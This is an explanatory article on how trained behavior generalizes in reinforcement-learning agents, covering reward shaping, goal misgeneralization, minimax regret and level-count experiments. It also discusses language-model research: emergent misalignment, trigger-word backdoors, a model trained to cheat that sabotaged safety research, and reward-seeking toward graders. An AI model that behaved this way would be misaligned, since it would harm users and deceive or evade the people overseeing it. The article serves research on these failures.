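# How behavior shaping generalizes in reinforcement-learning agents trained from scratch

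## Background: training from scratch and training from a pretrained model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent might play Go, steer a robot or look for a way through a maze. It tries actions without being shown the right one, receives a number, called a reward, that scores the outcome, and learns to repeat actions that scored well.

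Many reinforcement-learning agents learn from scratch. Their neural network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) start at random values, and they learn only from reward in the environment, without human text, video or demonstrations. To make a chat assistant, by contrast, a developer first trains a language model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then trains it to be helpful. The first stage gives the network a great deal of knowledge and many tendencies, called its pretrained prior, which influence how it generalizes from anything it learns next.

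Whether a developer trains an agent from scratch or starts from a pretrained model, they can train a behavior only in some situations and have to predict how the agent will behave in the rest. Training a pretrained language model on a few thousand examples can change its behavior across many unrelated situations. It is much less obvious what to expect from an agent that began with random weights.

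### A maze agent

A simple example is an agent in a small grid maze that contains a piece of cheese. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a picture of the maze from above, and chooses an action: up, down, left or right. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives no reward. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. In practice the policy assigns each action a probability, and the agent samples from those probabilities.

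With random weights the agent wanders. Sooner or later it stumbles on the cheese, and the training algorithm then makes the actions that led there likelier. One of the simplest algorithms applies this update after each action:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The return $G$ is the total reward the agent collects from that moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less. The gradient term is the direction of weight change that raises the action's probability fastest. The update therefore raises an action's probability more when a higher return follows it, and leaves the weights unchanged when the return is zero.

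Suppose, as a made-up example, that each of the four actions at one junction has a probability of 25 percent. The policy keeps one adjustable score per action, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The agent goes right and finds the cheese, so $G = 1$. With a step size of 1, the update raises the score for "right" by 0.75 and lowers the other three by 0.25 each, which increases the probability of going right to about 48 percent. Real training uses far smaller steps and many episodes.

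An agent with a neural network policy generalizes because the network uses the same weights at every junction. Making "right" more likely at this junction also changes what the agent does at junctions it has never visited, whereas a policy with separate scores for each junction would change only at this one. The effect at other junctions may help or hurt, depending on whether the network has learned to respond to the cheese or, for example, to the corner where the cheese usually was.

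*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the underlying idea partly to Edward Thorndike, a psychologist who in 1898 shut cats in latched boxes with food in view outside. The first cat to escape the simplest box clawed and pushed for 160 seconds before hitting the latch by accident. It improved gradually, without sudden insight, and by its 24th trial it pressed the latch within 6 seconds.

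### Two senses of shaping

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner first fed a pigeon for turning slightly towards a spot, then only for moving closer to it, and finally only for touching it with its beak. In the broad sense, behavior shaping means training an agent towards a desired behavior, whether through reward, feedback or the choice of training situations.

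Reward shaping is one form of it. The encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* defines the technique as supplementing the natural reward that most problems have, such as a win or a loss in a game, with further rewards for progress towards a good solution. In the maze, a designer might give the agent a small reward for every step that brings it closer to the cheese. This can help because an agent that wanders at random in a large maze may almost never find the cheese, and until it does, it receives no reward for the update above to use.

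The extra rewards can also produce unintended behavior. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. It earned reward on the half of each circle that brought it nearer to the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

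Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions with a goal worth 100 at the right-hand end. Every step has a reward of −1. If a bonus of 3 is added for each step to the right, a step right gives a total of 2 and a step back left still gives −1. A round trip therefore gives a net reward of 1, and the agent can repeat it forever, while it receives the goal's reward only once.

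A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential as it moves from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. In the row of positions, this amounts to charging 3 for each step away from the goal as well as paying 3 for each step towards it. A round trip then loses 2, exactly what it lost before anyone added a bonus. More generally, the bonus changes the value of starting from state $s$ by $-\Phi(s)$ whatever policy the agent follows, so the ranking of policies stays the same and the best policy remains the best.

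The bicycle agent's reward was flawed because circling scored well under it. Agents trained with a sound reward can also fail by competently pursuing a different goal in a new situation, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the first phase of training a language model, the model is given the beginning of a document and has to predict what comes next, usually without any reward. The documents include books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. Predicting them well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants for himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character wants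 and knows. The same is true for a politician's speeches or an argument between strangers on a forum. A model that predicts human text well has therefore learned to simulate many characters, which the paper calls personas.

A pretrained model can already serve as a crude chatbot if developers write a document as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", insert the user's question and let the model continue the text. Post-training then adjusts the weights to make the Assistant's replies more helpful, more accurate and less harmful. Developers often fine-tune the model afterward by training it further on a narrow task. Fine-tuning can use a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining and still change the model's behavior well beyond that task.

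### Emergent misalignment

The best-known demonstration of that reach was accidental. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new coding tasks. Its behavior also changed in ways unrelated to code. Its answers to ordinary questions included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman.

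To measure this, the researchers asked the model the same eight open-ended questions many times. A second copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behavior in a language model after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

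In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not develop this misbehavior. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. The insecure code was the same in both conditions, so it cannot be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind the code makes the difference. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misbehavior either.

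Even in a language model, a trained behavior spreads furthest into situations that resemble the training situations. Misaligned answers became more frequent when the questions required answers in the form of Python code, and they appeared in some models that had seemed fine when answering in plain prose. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences written by a model instructed to be "evil and misaligned". Misalignment was strongest when the test questions resembled the training data in format. The researchers could also produce models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger word appeared.

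Post-training teaches assistants about good and bad conduct, and perhaps this makes it easy to flip them from one to the other. To check, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an Alibaba Cloud model that had been through pretraining only, on the insecure code. It also gave misaligned answers at a high rate, higher than its post-trained version did on the same test. The exact rates deserve some caution because this model answers everything in code, which blurs the line between insecure code and a malicious answer. Still, post-training does not seem necessary for emergent misalignment. The experiment cannot establish that pretraining is necessary, since every model in it had been pretrained and a network with random weights could not have answered the questions.

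### The persona selection model

The persona selection model is an attempt to explain results like these. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a language model a probability distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about the Assistant in a dialogue, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. During post-training, each training example serves as evidence, shifting weight toward hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that reply and away from the others. The finished system's behavior can then be predicted by asking what the Assistant would do under the revised distribution. On this account, users mostly interact with a character that post-training has selected and refined.

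Bayes' rule can illustrate how this could work, again with invented numbers. Suppose the model initially gives odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is honest rather than malicious. A malicious Assistant would put an unrequested security hole in half of its replies, and an honest one would do so in one reply in a hundred. Each insecure training example then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after two examples the odds are roughly 25 to 1 that the Assistant is malicious. If the user asked for insecure code, however, an honest Assistant would write it about as readily as a malicious one. The multiplier would then be close to 1 and the odds would hardly change, which matches the control experiment. Actual fine-tuning is much slower, but the arithmetic suggests that a model needs little evidence to move between characters it can already simulate.

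Anthropic has a similar case of its own. According to a shorter summary for general readers, also called *The persona selection model*, training the company's model Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research and to express a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking for the cheating during training removed the effect. (Other language models have learned to cheat without turning broadly bad, so the inference from cheating to malice is not automatic.)

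Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found the internal feature in GPT-4o that most strongly controls emergent misalignment. Amplifying this feature increases the bad behavior, and suppressing it reduces it. The feature also activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. This is roughly what we would expect if fine-tuning had moved the model towards a type of character it had already learned in pretraining.

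A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *The persona selection model* argued that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, the commenter reasoned, so the theory's supporters could also have claimed success if the fine-tuned model had stayed benign. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples look egregious, unlike ordinary sloppiness, and pointed to a clearer case in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it lived in the 19th century, and said there were 38 US states. The commenter conceded that this case is harder to explain away but maintained that predictions made in advance would be worth much more than explanations afterwards. The complaint is fair, because the invented odds above would change if they included a larger share of careless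 programmers.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is a single consistent character, that the model always stays in character, or that post-training teaches no new skills. They also do not claim that the persona explains everything the system does, and they describe a range of views on how much it explains. At one end, the network is like a neutral operating system on which the Assistant runs, and all goal-directed behavior belongs to the character. At the other end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. They are unsure where in this range the truth lies.

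They take a clearer position on a strict reading, which they label "fine-tuning = conditioning" and judge "somewhat too strong" for the evidence. On this reading, a fine-tuned model still only predicts text, and the new examples have only changed its estimate of what sort of document it is continuing. In one of their tests, the user's side of a dialogue describes a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, Claude Sonnet 4.5 will get a harmless probability exercise, and if it lands tails, a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply. When the model itself continues the user's text, it writes "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The same model before post-training typically splits about evenly. A pure predictor has no evident reason to favor heads, so post-training seems to have changed something beyond the Assistant's own lines. They think either of two explanations could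 work: the network itself may have a preference, or the Assistant's traits may affect how the model writes other voices.

The theory relies on the idea that post-training mostly draws out what the model learned in pretraining, and Anthropic acknowledges that longer and more intensive post-training might make systems less persona-like. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory becoming a worse guide in that time, but they think it could.

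### Agents with no characters to select

Agents trained from scratch are a limiting case in this discussion. Marks and colleagues observe that networks with random initial weights can learn goal-directed behavior through reinforcement learning alone. They cite 2017 work by Silver and colleagues on AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go without learning from human games. They conclude that because AlphaZero had essentially no pretrained prior, its agency is "necessarily shoggoth-like rather than persona-like".

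The Bayesian argument applies only if the model already contains an honest character and a malicious one, so that training can shift probability between them. The maze agent starts from random weights, which contain neither, so training has to build whatever goal the agent ends up pursuing.

This argument is based on how the agents were made. The post contains no measurements of them, and its authors say that goal-directed behavior has no well-established definition. The argument rules out characters learned from human text, because the agents were trained without any. It leaves open whether an agent with long experience of many tasks might build up a repertoire of its own, from which further training could select, and it doesn't show how far a single trained behavior will spread. The experiments, network inspections and observations below test the argument on those points.

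## Theory: why reward does not settle behavior in new situations

Suppose that in every maze the agent trains on, the cheese is in the top right corner. One possible policy goes to the cheese, while another goes to the top right corner and ignores the cheese. The two policies would act differently if the cheese were elsewhere, but they choose the same actions throughout training and earn the same return, so the training algorithm cannot use reward to choose between them.

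Many more policies earn the same training reward. If ten junctions never appear in the training mazes and each offers four actions, there are $4^{10}$ ways to choose actions at those junctions, a little over a million, and all of them earn the same training reward. Most would look senseless. Trained networks tend to behave less arbitrarily, so something besides reward must narrow the possibilities. Machine-learning researchers call it inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to arrive at certain solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. The counterpart in Bayesian statistics is the prior, the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees any data.

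### Two characters and two examples

An invented example shows how much a prior can do. A model contains two characters. The good one has a prior probability of 0.99 and writes insecure code 1 percent of the time. The bad one has a prior probability of 0.01 and writes insecure code 90 percent of the time. After two insecure training examples, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{two insecure examples}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9^2}{0.01 \times 0.9^2 + 0.99 \times 0.01^2} \approx 0.99$$

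So far this is much like the earlier calculation about an honest and a malicious Assistant. But the characters also do things other than write code. Suppose the bad character gives harmful medical advice half the time and the good one never does. Before training, the model gives harmful medical advice 0.5 percent of the time. After two examples unrelated to medicine, it does so 49 percent of the time.

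A different prior could keep the same numbers but make coding habits and advice habits independent, so that having one bad habit no longer makes the other more likely. Each bad habit still has a prior probability of 1 percent. Two insecure examples still raise the probability of the bad coding habit to 99 percent, but the probability of harmful advice stays at 0.5 percent.

The insecure examples are equally probable under both priors, so no amount of insecure code could show which prior is right. A learner that began with equal weight on the two would keep that weighting and give harmful advice about 25 percent of the time. Information about which traits go together has to come from something other than these examples. A language model can get it from human text, but an agent with random weights has to get it from the structure of its network or from its own experience in the environment.

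### Where the Bayesian picture fails

Real training departs from this arithmetic because gradient descent adjusts the weights a little at a time in whatever direction improves the score, rather than calculating posterior probabilities. Its result can depend on the step size, the order of the examples and the length of training. In reinforcement learning, the result can also depend on which actions the agent happens to try, because it learns only from those.

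In a simple example, an agent starts each maze by choosing among three options. It follows rule A 30 percent of the time and rule B 3 percent of the time, and otherwise wanders. Both rules lead to the cheese and earn 1, and wandering earns nothing. A Bayesian learner would keep the odds between the rules at 10 to 1, because both account for the reward equally well. Under the update rule given earlier, with a step size of 1, an option's score changes on average by its probability times the difference between its return and the average return, which is 0.33 here. Rule A's score rises by about 0.20 and rule B's by 0.02. After one average update the odds are about 12 to 1, and they keep growing. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses the phrase "rich-get-richer dynamics" in a similar analysis of how a language model's starting point affects later reinforcement learning.

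A network with random weights also has biases. A convolutional network, a common kind for processing images, applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so a detector it learns for cheese in one place also responds to cheese elsewhere. Because the network uses the same weights in every maze, training in one maze also tends to change its behavior in others that look similar. The independent prior therefore understates how far a behavior can spread in such an agent. The agent's behaviors are linked by which pictures the network treats alike, rather than by anything like good or bad character.

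Once an agent has learned a first task, its weights are no longer random, so that task can influence how it generalizes from a second. Brown and Young (2026) study such agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

### A definition of goal misgeneralization

A mouse that runs to an empty corner has failed, but it doesn't look incompetent. To say that it has the wrong goal, we need some test of whether it is pursuing a goal at all. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a statistical test that compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Either an "agent" is optimizing some reward function $R$, or a "device" is following a fixed policy $d$ without optimizing anything. Each explanation averages over many possibilities:

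$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\, \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The two $\eta$ terms are the prior probabilities of the reward function $R$ and the device $d$. The terms next to them are the probabilities that an agent with goal $R$, or the device $d$, would produce the trajectory $\tau$. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average for the trajectories it produces there.

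As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the mouse takes ten moves straight to the empty corner. If the mouse is a device following a fixed rule, and an observer considers every such rule equally likely, each move has a probability of one in four and the whole path has a probability of about one in a million. An agent that wants to reach the corner, and makes the right move 90 percent of the time, produces the path with a probability of 0.35. Even if the observer gave that goal a prior probability of only 1 percent, the path's probability under the agent explanation would be at least 0.0035, more than 3,000 times its probability under the device explanation. If the mouse instead shuffled back and forth between two squares, the test would class this as a capability failure, because few goals make such a path likely, while a fixed rule for just those two squares reproduces it exactly.

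The verdict depends on the priors the observer picks and on how likely the observer assumes an agent with a given goal is to take a given path. One common choice makes a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Another is to train an agent on $R$ and see how often it takes the path, but Langosco and colleagues note that this is impossible to compute in practice. Some goals also remain tied, such as "go to the top right corner" and "go as far up and to the right as the walls allow," which predict the same ten moves. The definition concerns only behavior, so a network could meet it without containing anything an engineer would recognize as a stored goal.

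The distinction still matters in practice, because an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

Langosco and colleagues suggest two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization:

- The training environment is varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Without this, agents tend to memorize sequences of moves that fail elsewhere.
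- Some proxy goal correlates with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it in the new environment. An agent that earned high reward in training must have been doing something that correlated with the reward.

Both conditions are easy to meet, since almost every practical problem requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But an agent may still learn the intended goal when both are met. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect agents to adopt proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it relies on simpler features or because it is "denser", meaning that it is satisfied more often along the way.

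They compare this to evolution, which selects for the number of descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love. They also cite earlier work by Singh and colleagues, who noted that a learner with limited experience often scores better on the true reward if it trains on a proxy, which is why designers use reward shaping. So an agent that acquires a proxy has not necessarily learned badly, judged by the reward it was earning.

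### Rare levels and approximate training

In practice, the proxy will sometimes fail during training too. For example, one maze in a hundred might have its cheese away from the corner, and an agent that heads for the corner loses reward there. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out when such levels are too rare to rule out the wrong goal in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

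Their analysis starts with $V^R(\pi; \theta)$, the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, on a scale from 0 to 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels is $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. When the agent is deployed, the $C$-distinguishing share rises to $\beta$. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

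Standard reinforcement learning tries to maximize expected value, here the average return over the training levels. No real training run does this perfectly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that training finds some policy within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best average. By Theorem 1, if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy within that tolerance pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and falls short of the best true return there by more than $\beta C$.

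A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, the distinguishing levels make up a share $\beta$ of the total, and the same policy can lose more than $C$ in each of them.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, and ignore the discount on later rewards. A mouse that always runs to the corner and stays there earns a reward of 1 in 99% of training mazes and 0 in the rest. Its average reward is 0.99, which is 0.01 below the best possible 1.00, so training that tolerates a loss of 0.02 may stop there. If 90% of the mazes in deployment have the cheese elsewhere, the mouse's average falls to 0.10. With $C = 0.5$, the theorem guarantees a shortfall of more than 0.45, and here it is 0.90.

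The theorem shows only that training can end this way. A policy that goes to the cheese is also within the tolerance, and the paper explicitly leaves inductive bias out of its analysis, so the theorem doesn't give a probability for either outcome. It also doesn't guarantee good behavior when $\alpha$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses 0.05, which exceeds the tolerance, but one that ignores the cheese in a third of the distinguishing mazes loses about 0.017, which is still within it.

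### Minimax regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then consider a different training objective, based on regret. A policy's regret in a level is the difference between the best possible return and the return the policy gets:

$$G^R(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi'; \theta) - V^R(\pi; \theta)$$

In minimax expected regret training, an adversary chooses the mix of levels that gives each candidate policy its highest expected regret. The objective is to find the policy for which this highest regret is smallest. By Theorem 2, every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has an expected return in deployment within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever share of the deployment levels is distinguishing.

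This works because the theorem assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the smallest worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the one in deployment. For the mouse that runs to the corner, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, however rare they were in the original training mix. The mouse's regret would then be 1 rather than 0.01, far above a tolerance of 0.02.

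An adversary that selects levels where the agent earns little reward could choose mazes in which a wall seals off the cheese. Every policy earns 0 there, so the agent has nothing to learn. Regret is also 0 because no policy could do better, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing such a maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an objective based on the lowest return can still permit goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little reward under any policy.

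The guarantee holds even if the designer doesn't know what the proxy is, but it has several other requirements, above all that the reward be correct in the rare levels. Suppose the reward function has a bug and rewards the mouse for reaching the corner whenever the cheese is somewhere else. The adversary would then select mazes where a cheese-seeking mouse loses reward, and training would teach the mouse to go to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may well be wrong in such unusual cases, because designers had not thought about them.

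Training must also be able to reach the distinguishing levels, for example through a simulator that can generate them, and deployment must stay within the same space of levels. If the simulator cannot produce a maze with two pieces of cheese, the theorem does not cover that maze. The adversary can be imperfect, but the bound worsens in proportion to its shortfall. If the agent can't see the whole level, even the best fixed policy may have some unavoidable regret, which the bound has to allow for. The experiments on which goal an agent carries into new situations test how close practical training methods come to this ideal.

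### Uncertainty about which environment the agent is in

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that ordinary training can produce a poor policy even when the training and test levels come from the same distribution.

In one thought experiment, a robotic zookeeper must find the otters to feed them. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows where the otters are. If the number of training zoos is limited, the robot can learn to interpret all their maps perfectly, which makes reading the map the best policy in training. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95 percent of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek. Training gave it no reason to peek, because peeking worked less well than reading the map in every training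 zoo.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested this idea on a small task. An agent sees a picture from FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, and has to name which of ten categories it belongs to. If the agent guesses wrong, it loses 1 point and tries again with the same picture. A right guess ends the episode without a penalty. They trained an agent with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring. On a new picture, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess at every step. Two simple variants performed identically in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked down its list of choices from most to least preferred.

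Repeating a wrong guess can more than double the points an agent loses. Suppose two agents have the same knowledge of clothing, their first guesses are right for 90 percent of new pictures, and an episode stops after 20 guesses. The agent that repeats its guess loses 20 points on each of the other pictures, or 2 points per picture on average. The agent that tries each category in turn makes at most nine mistakes before it reaches the right one, so it loses at most 0.9 points per picture on average.

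The formal version of the argument uses two standard models. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the agent sees everything about the current state that matters for what happens next. In a partially observed one, a POMDP, some of that information is hidden. A maze seen from above looks like an MDP. But after a limited number of training levels, many different MDPs are consistent with what the agent has experienced, and they disagree about what earns reward in levels it hasn't seen. The agent is therefore in a situation like this: at the start of each test episode, chance selects one MDP $\mathcal{M}$ from the posterior distribution $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training evidence, and nobody tells the agent which one it is. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP, "epistemic" because the hidden part is something the agent doesn't know rather than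 something the picture leaves out. They prove that a policy's return in it equals its expected return at test time:

$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{\text{po}}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M})}\left[ J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D} \right]$$

The best policy for this problem often hedges, as the zookeeper does when it peeks. Ordinary training instead optimizes the policy for the training levels as if they were the whole world. In a fully observed world, at least one optimal policy takes a fixed action in each state, regardless of what happened before. Such a policy can't try a different action in the same state after a wrong guess. Ghosh and colleagues show that the loss from ignoring the uncertainty can be arbitrarily large. Their method, LEEP, trains several policies to approximate the hedging solution, and it improved performance in new levels of several procedurally generated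 games.

The same argument applies to the cheese in the corner. After training, the mouse's experience is consistent with both a world that rewards cheese and a world that rewards the corner. Suppose the two are equally likely, each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 5 percent, and the cheese is now 5 steps from the start, with the corner 10 steps beyond it. A mouse that stops at the cheese has an expected return of 0.39. A mouse that continues to the corner when the episode does not end at the cheese has an expected return of 0.62. Ordinary training does not favor the second behavior, because one trip was always enough in the training mazes.

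A learner that hedges still needs a prior, because its posterior depends on one. The equality above assumes that the real environment is drawn from the prior the learner uses. In the maze, somebody had to choose the prior of one half. A learner with a badly wrong prior would hedge against the wrong possibilities.

### What varied training favors

Other theoretical work examines which habits grow during training, rather than which policies reward leaves open when the learner's biases are fixed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. This framework is meant to measure the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning, because debate about them has so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

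The post *Physics of RL* proposes one such pressure. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes a model more likely to become reward-seeking, which means that the model works out what its grader will reward and then does that. This strategy is general because it can work in any environment with a grader. In the post's toy model, each attempt at a task uses either reward-seeking or a skill specific to that task. The model can eventually master the task either way, and each approach improves faster the more often the model uses it. Practicing reward-seeking in one environment can also improve it in others. Suppose a round of practice improves reward-seeking by 1 unit in the environment where it takes place and by 0.1 units in every other environment, while a local skill improves only where the model practices it. With one environment, both gain 1 unit per round. With 101 environments and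 a round of practice in each, reward-seeking gains 11 units in every environment, while each local skill still gains 1. Reward-seeking can then overtake the local skills even if the model rarely uses it at first.

In the model's simulations, reward-seeking increased with the variety of environments, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred between environments at least as well as local skills did. The post describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that improving at a task through local skills does not improve reward-seeking. A commenter added that reward-seeking is not the only thing useful across environments, since arithmetic is too.

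Both works are mainly about language models, which can already reason about a grader before reinforcement learning begins. A maze agent with random weights cannot, so the general strategy it learns may be simpler, such as following open corridors. Varied training levels also favor the intended goal only if some of them separate that goal from the proxy. If the cheese is always in the top right corner, running there works however the walls are arranged, so changing only the walls does not favor looking for cheese over running to the corner.

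## Experiments on how much training a behavior needs before it transfers

To measure how far a behavior spreads, researchers can train agents on different numbers of levels and test them all on levels they have never seen. They usually do this in procedurally generated environments, games whose levels come from a program, because the supply of new levels is practically endless. They subtract an agent's average return on new levels from its average return on training levels and call the difference the generalization gap:

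$$\text{gap} = J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{test}}$$

A maze agent that finds the cheese in 95 percent of its training mazes and 60 percent of new ones has a generalization gap of 35 percentage points. A large gap means the agent has overfitted, so much of what it learned works only in the levels it trained on.

### Counting levels

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) measured how differently agents perform on familiar and new levels of CoinRun, a platform game they wrote for the purpose. The character starts at the far left of each level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right, past fixed and moving obstacles that kill on contact. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another agent on a new level in every episode, for 256 million steps each. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted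 substantially, and those trained on 16,000 still did noticeably worse on new levels than on familiar ones. The agent trained on a new level in every episode did best on new levels.

Every agent trained for the same number of steps, so the difference comes from the variety of levels rather than the amount of practice. The agent with an unlimited supply of levels played about 2 million of them. At the same pace, an agent with 4,000 levels would play each one about 500 times, and an agent with 100 levels would play each one about 20,000 times, giving it many chances to memorize them.

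The figure of 4,000 comes from a small network with three convolutional layers. A deeper network did better on new levels at every training-set size. In tests with 500 training levels, standard remedies for overfitting, such as covering random patches of the picture, also narrowed the gap. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped more than any of these remedies.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. Agents trained for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Those with small sets overfitted strongly in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and unseen levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, agents with larger sets eventually did better even on their training levels, whereas networks that learn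 from labeled examples commonly do worse on their training data as the set grows. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the agents' improvement to the mix of difficulties in a large set, which works like a curriculum.

In another experiment, their agents always played the same levels in the same order, moving to the next level after each success and starting over after each failure. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, almost nothing the agents had learned still worked.

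In the extreme case, agents train on a single level. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, using a dungeon game based on Zelda in which the player has to grab a key and leave through a door without dying. Agents trained on one hand-made level scored an average of 6.97 out of 8 on that level, but on three of the other four hand-made levels they scored lower than a player choosing actions at random. Agents trained on four of the levels scored only 1.91 out of 8 on the fifth.

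Training on generated levels made agents much better at new levels from the same generator, but it did not always help with levels from elsewhere. In Frogs, a game about crossing roads and rivers, Justesen and colleagues gradually increased the difficulty as the agents improved. The agents won 57 percent of new generated levels at the highest difficulty but none of the five hand-made levels, even though the two kinds were comparably difficult. They had learned to play only the kind of levels their generator produces.

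### The same benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

These level counts reflect the algorithms and computing budgets of 2018 to 2020, but researchers still use the benchmarks. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trained agents on 20 CoinRun levels and tested them on 500 new ones. The Procgen experiments in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) use 200 easy training levels per game, the number Cobbe and colleagues recommended in 2020 for researchers with little computing power.

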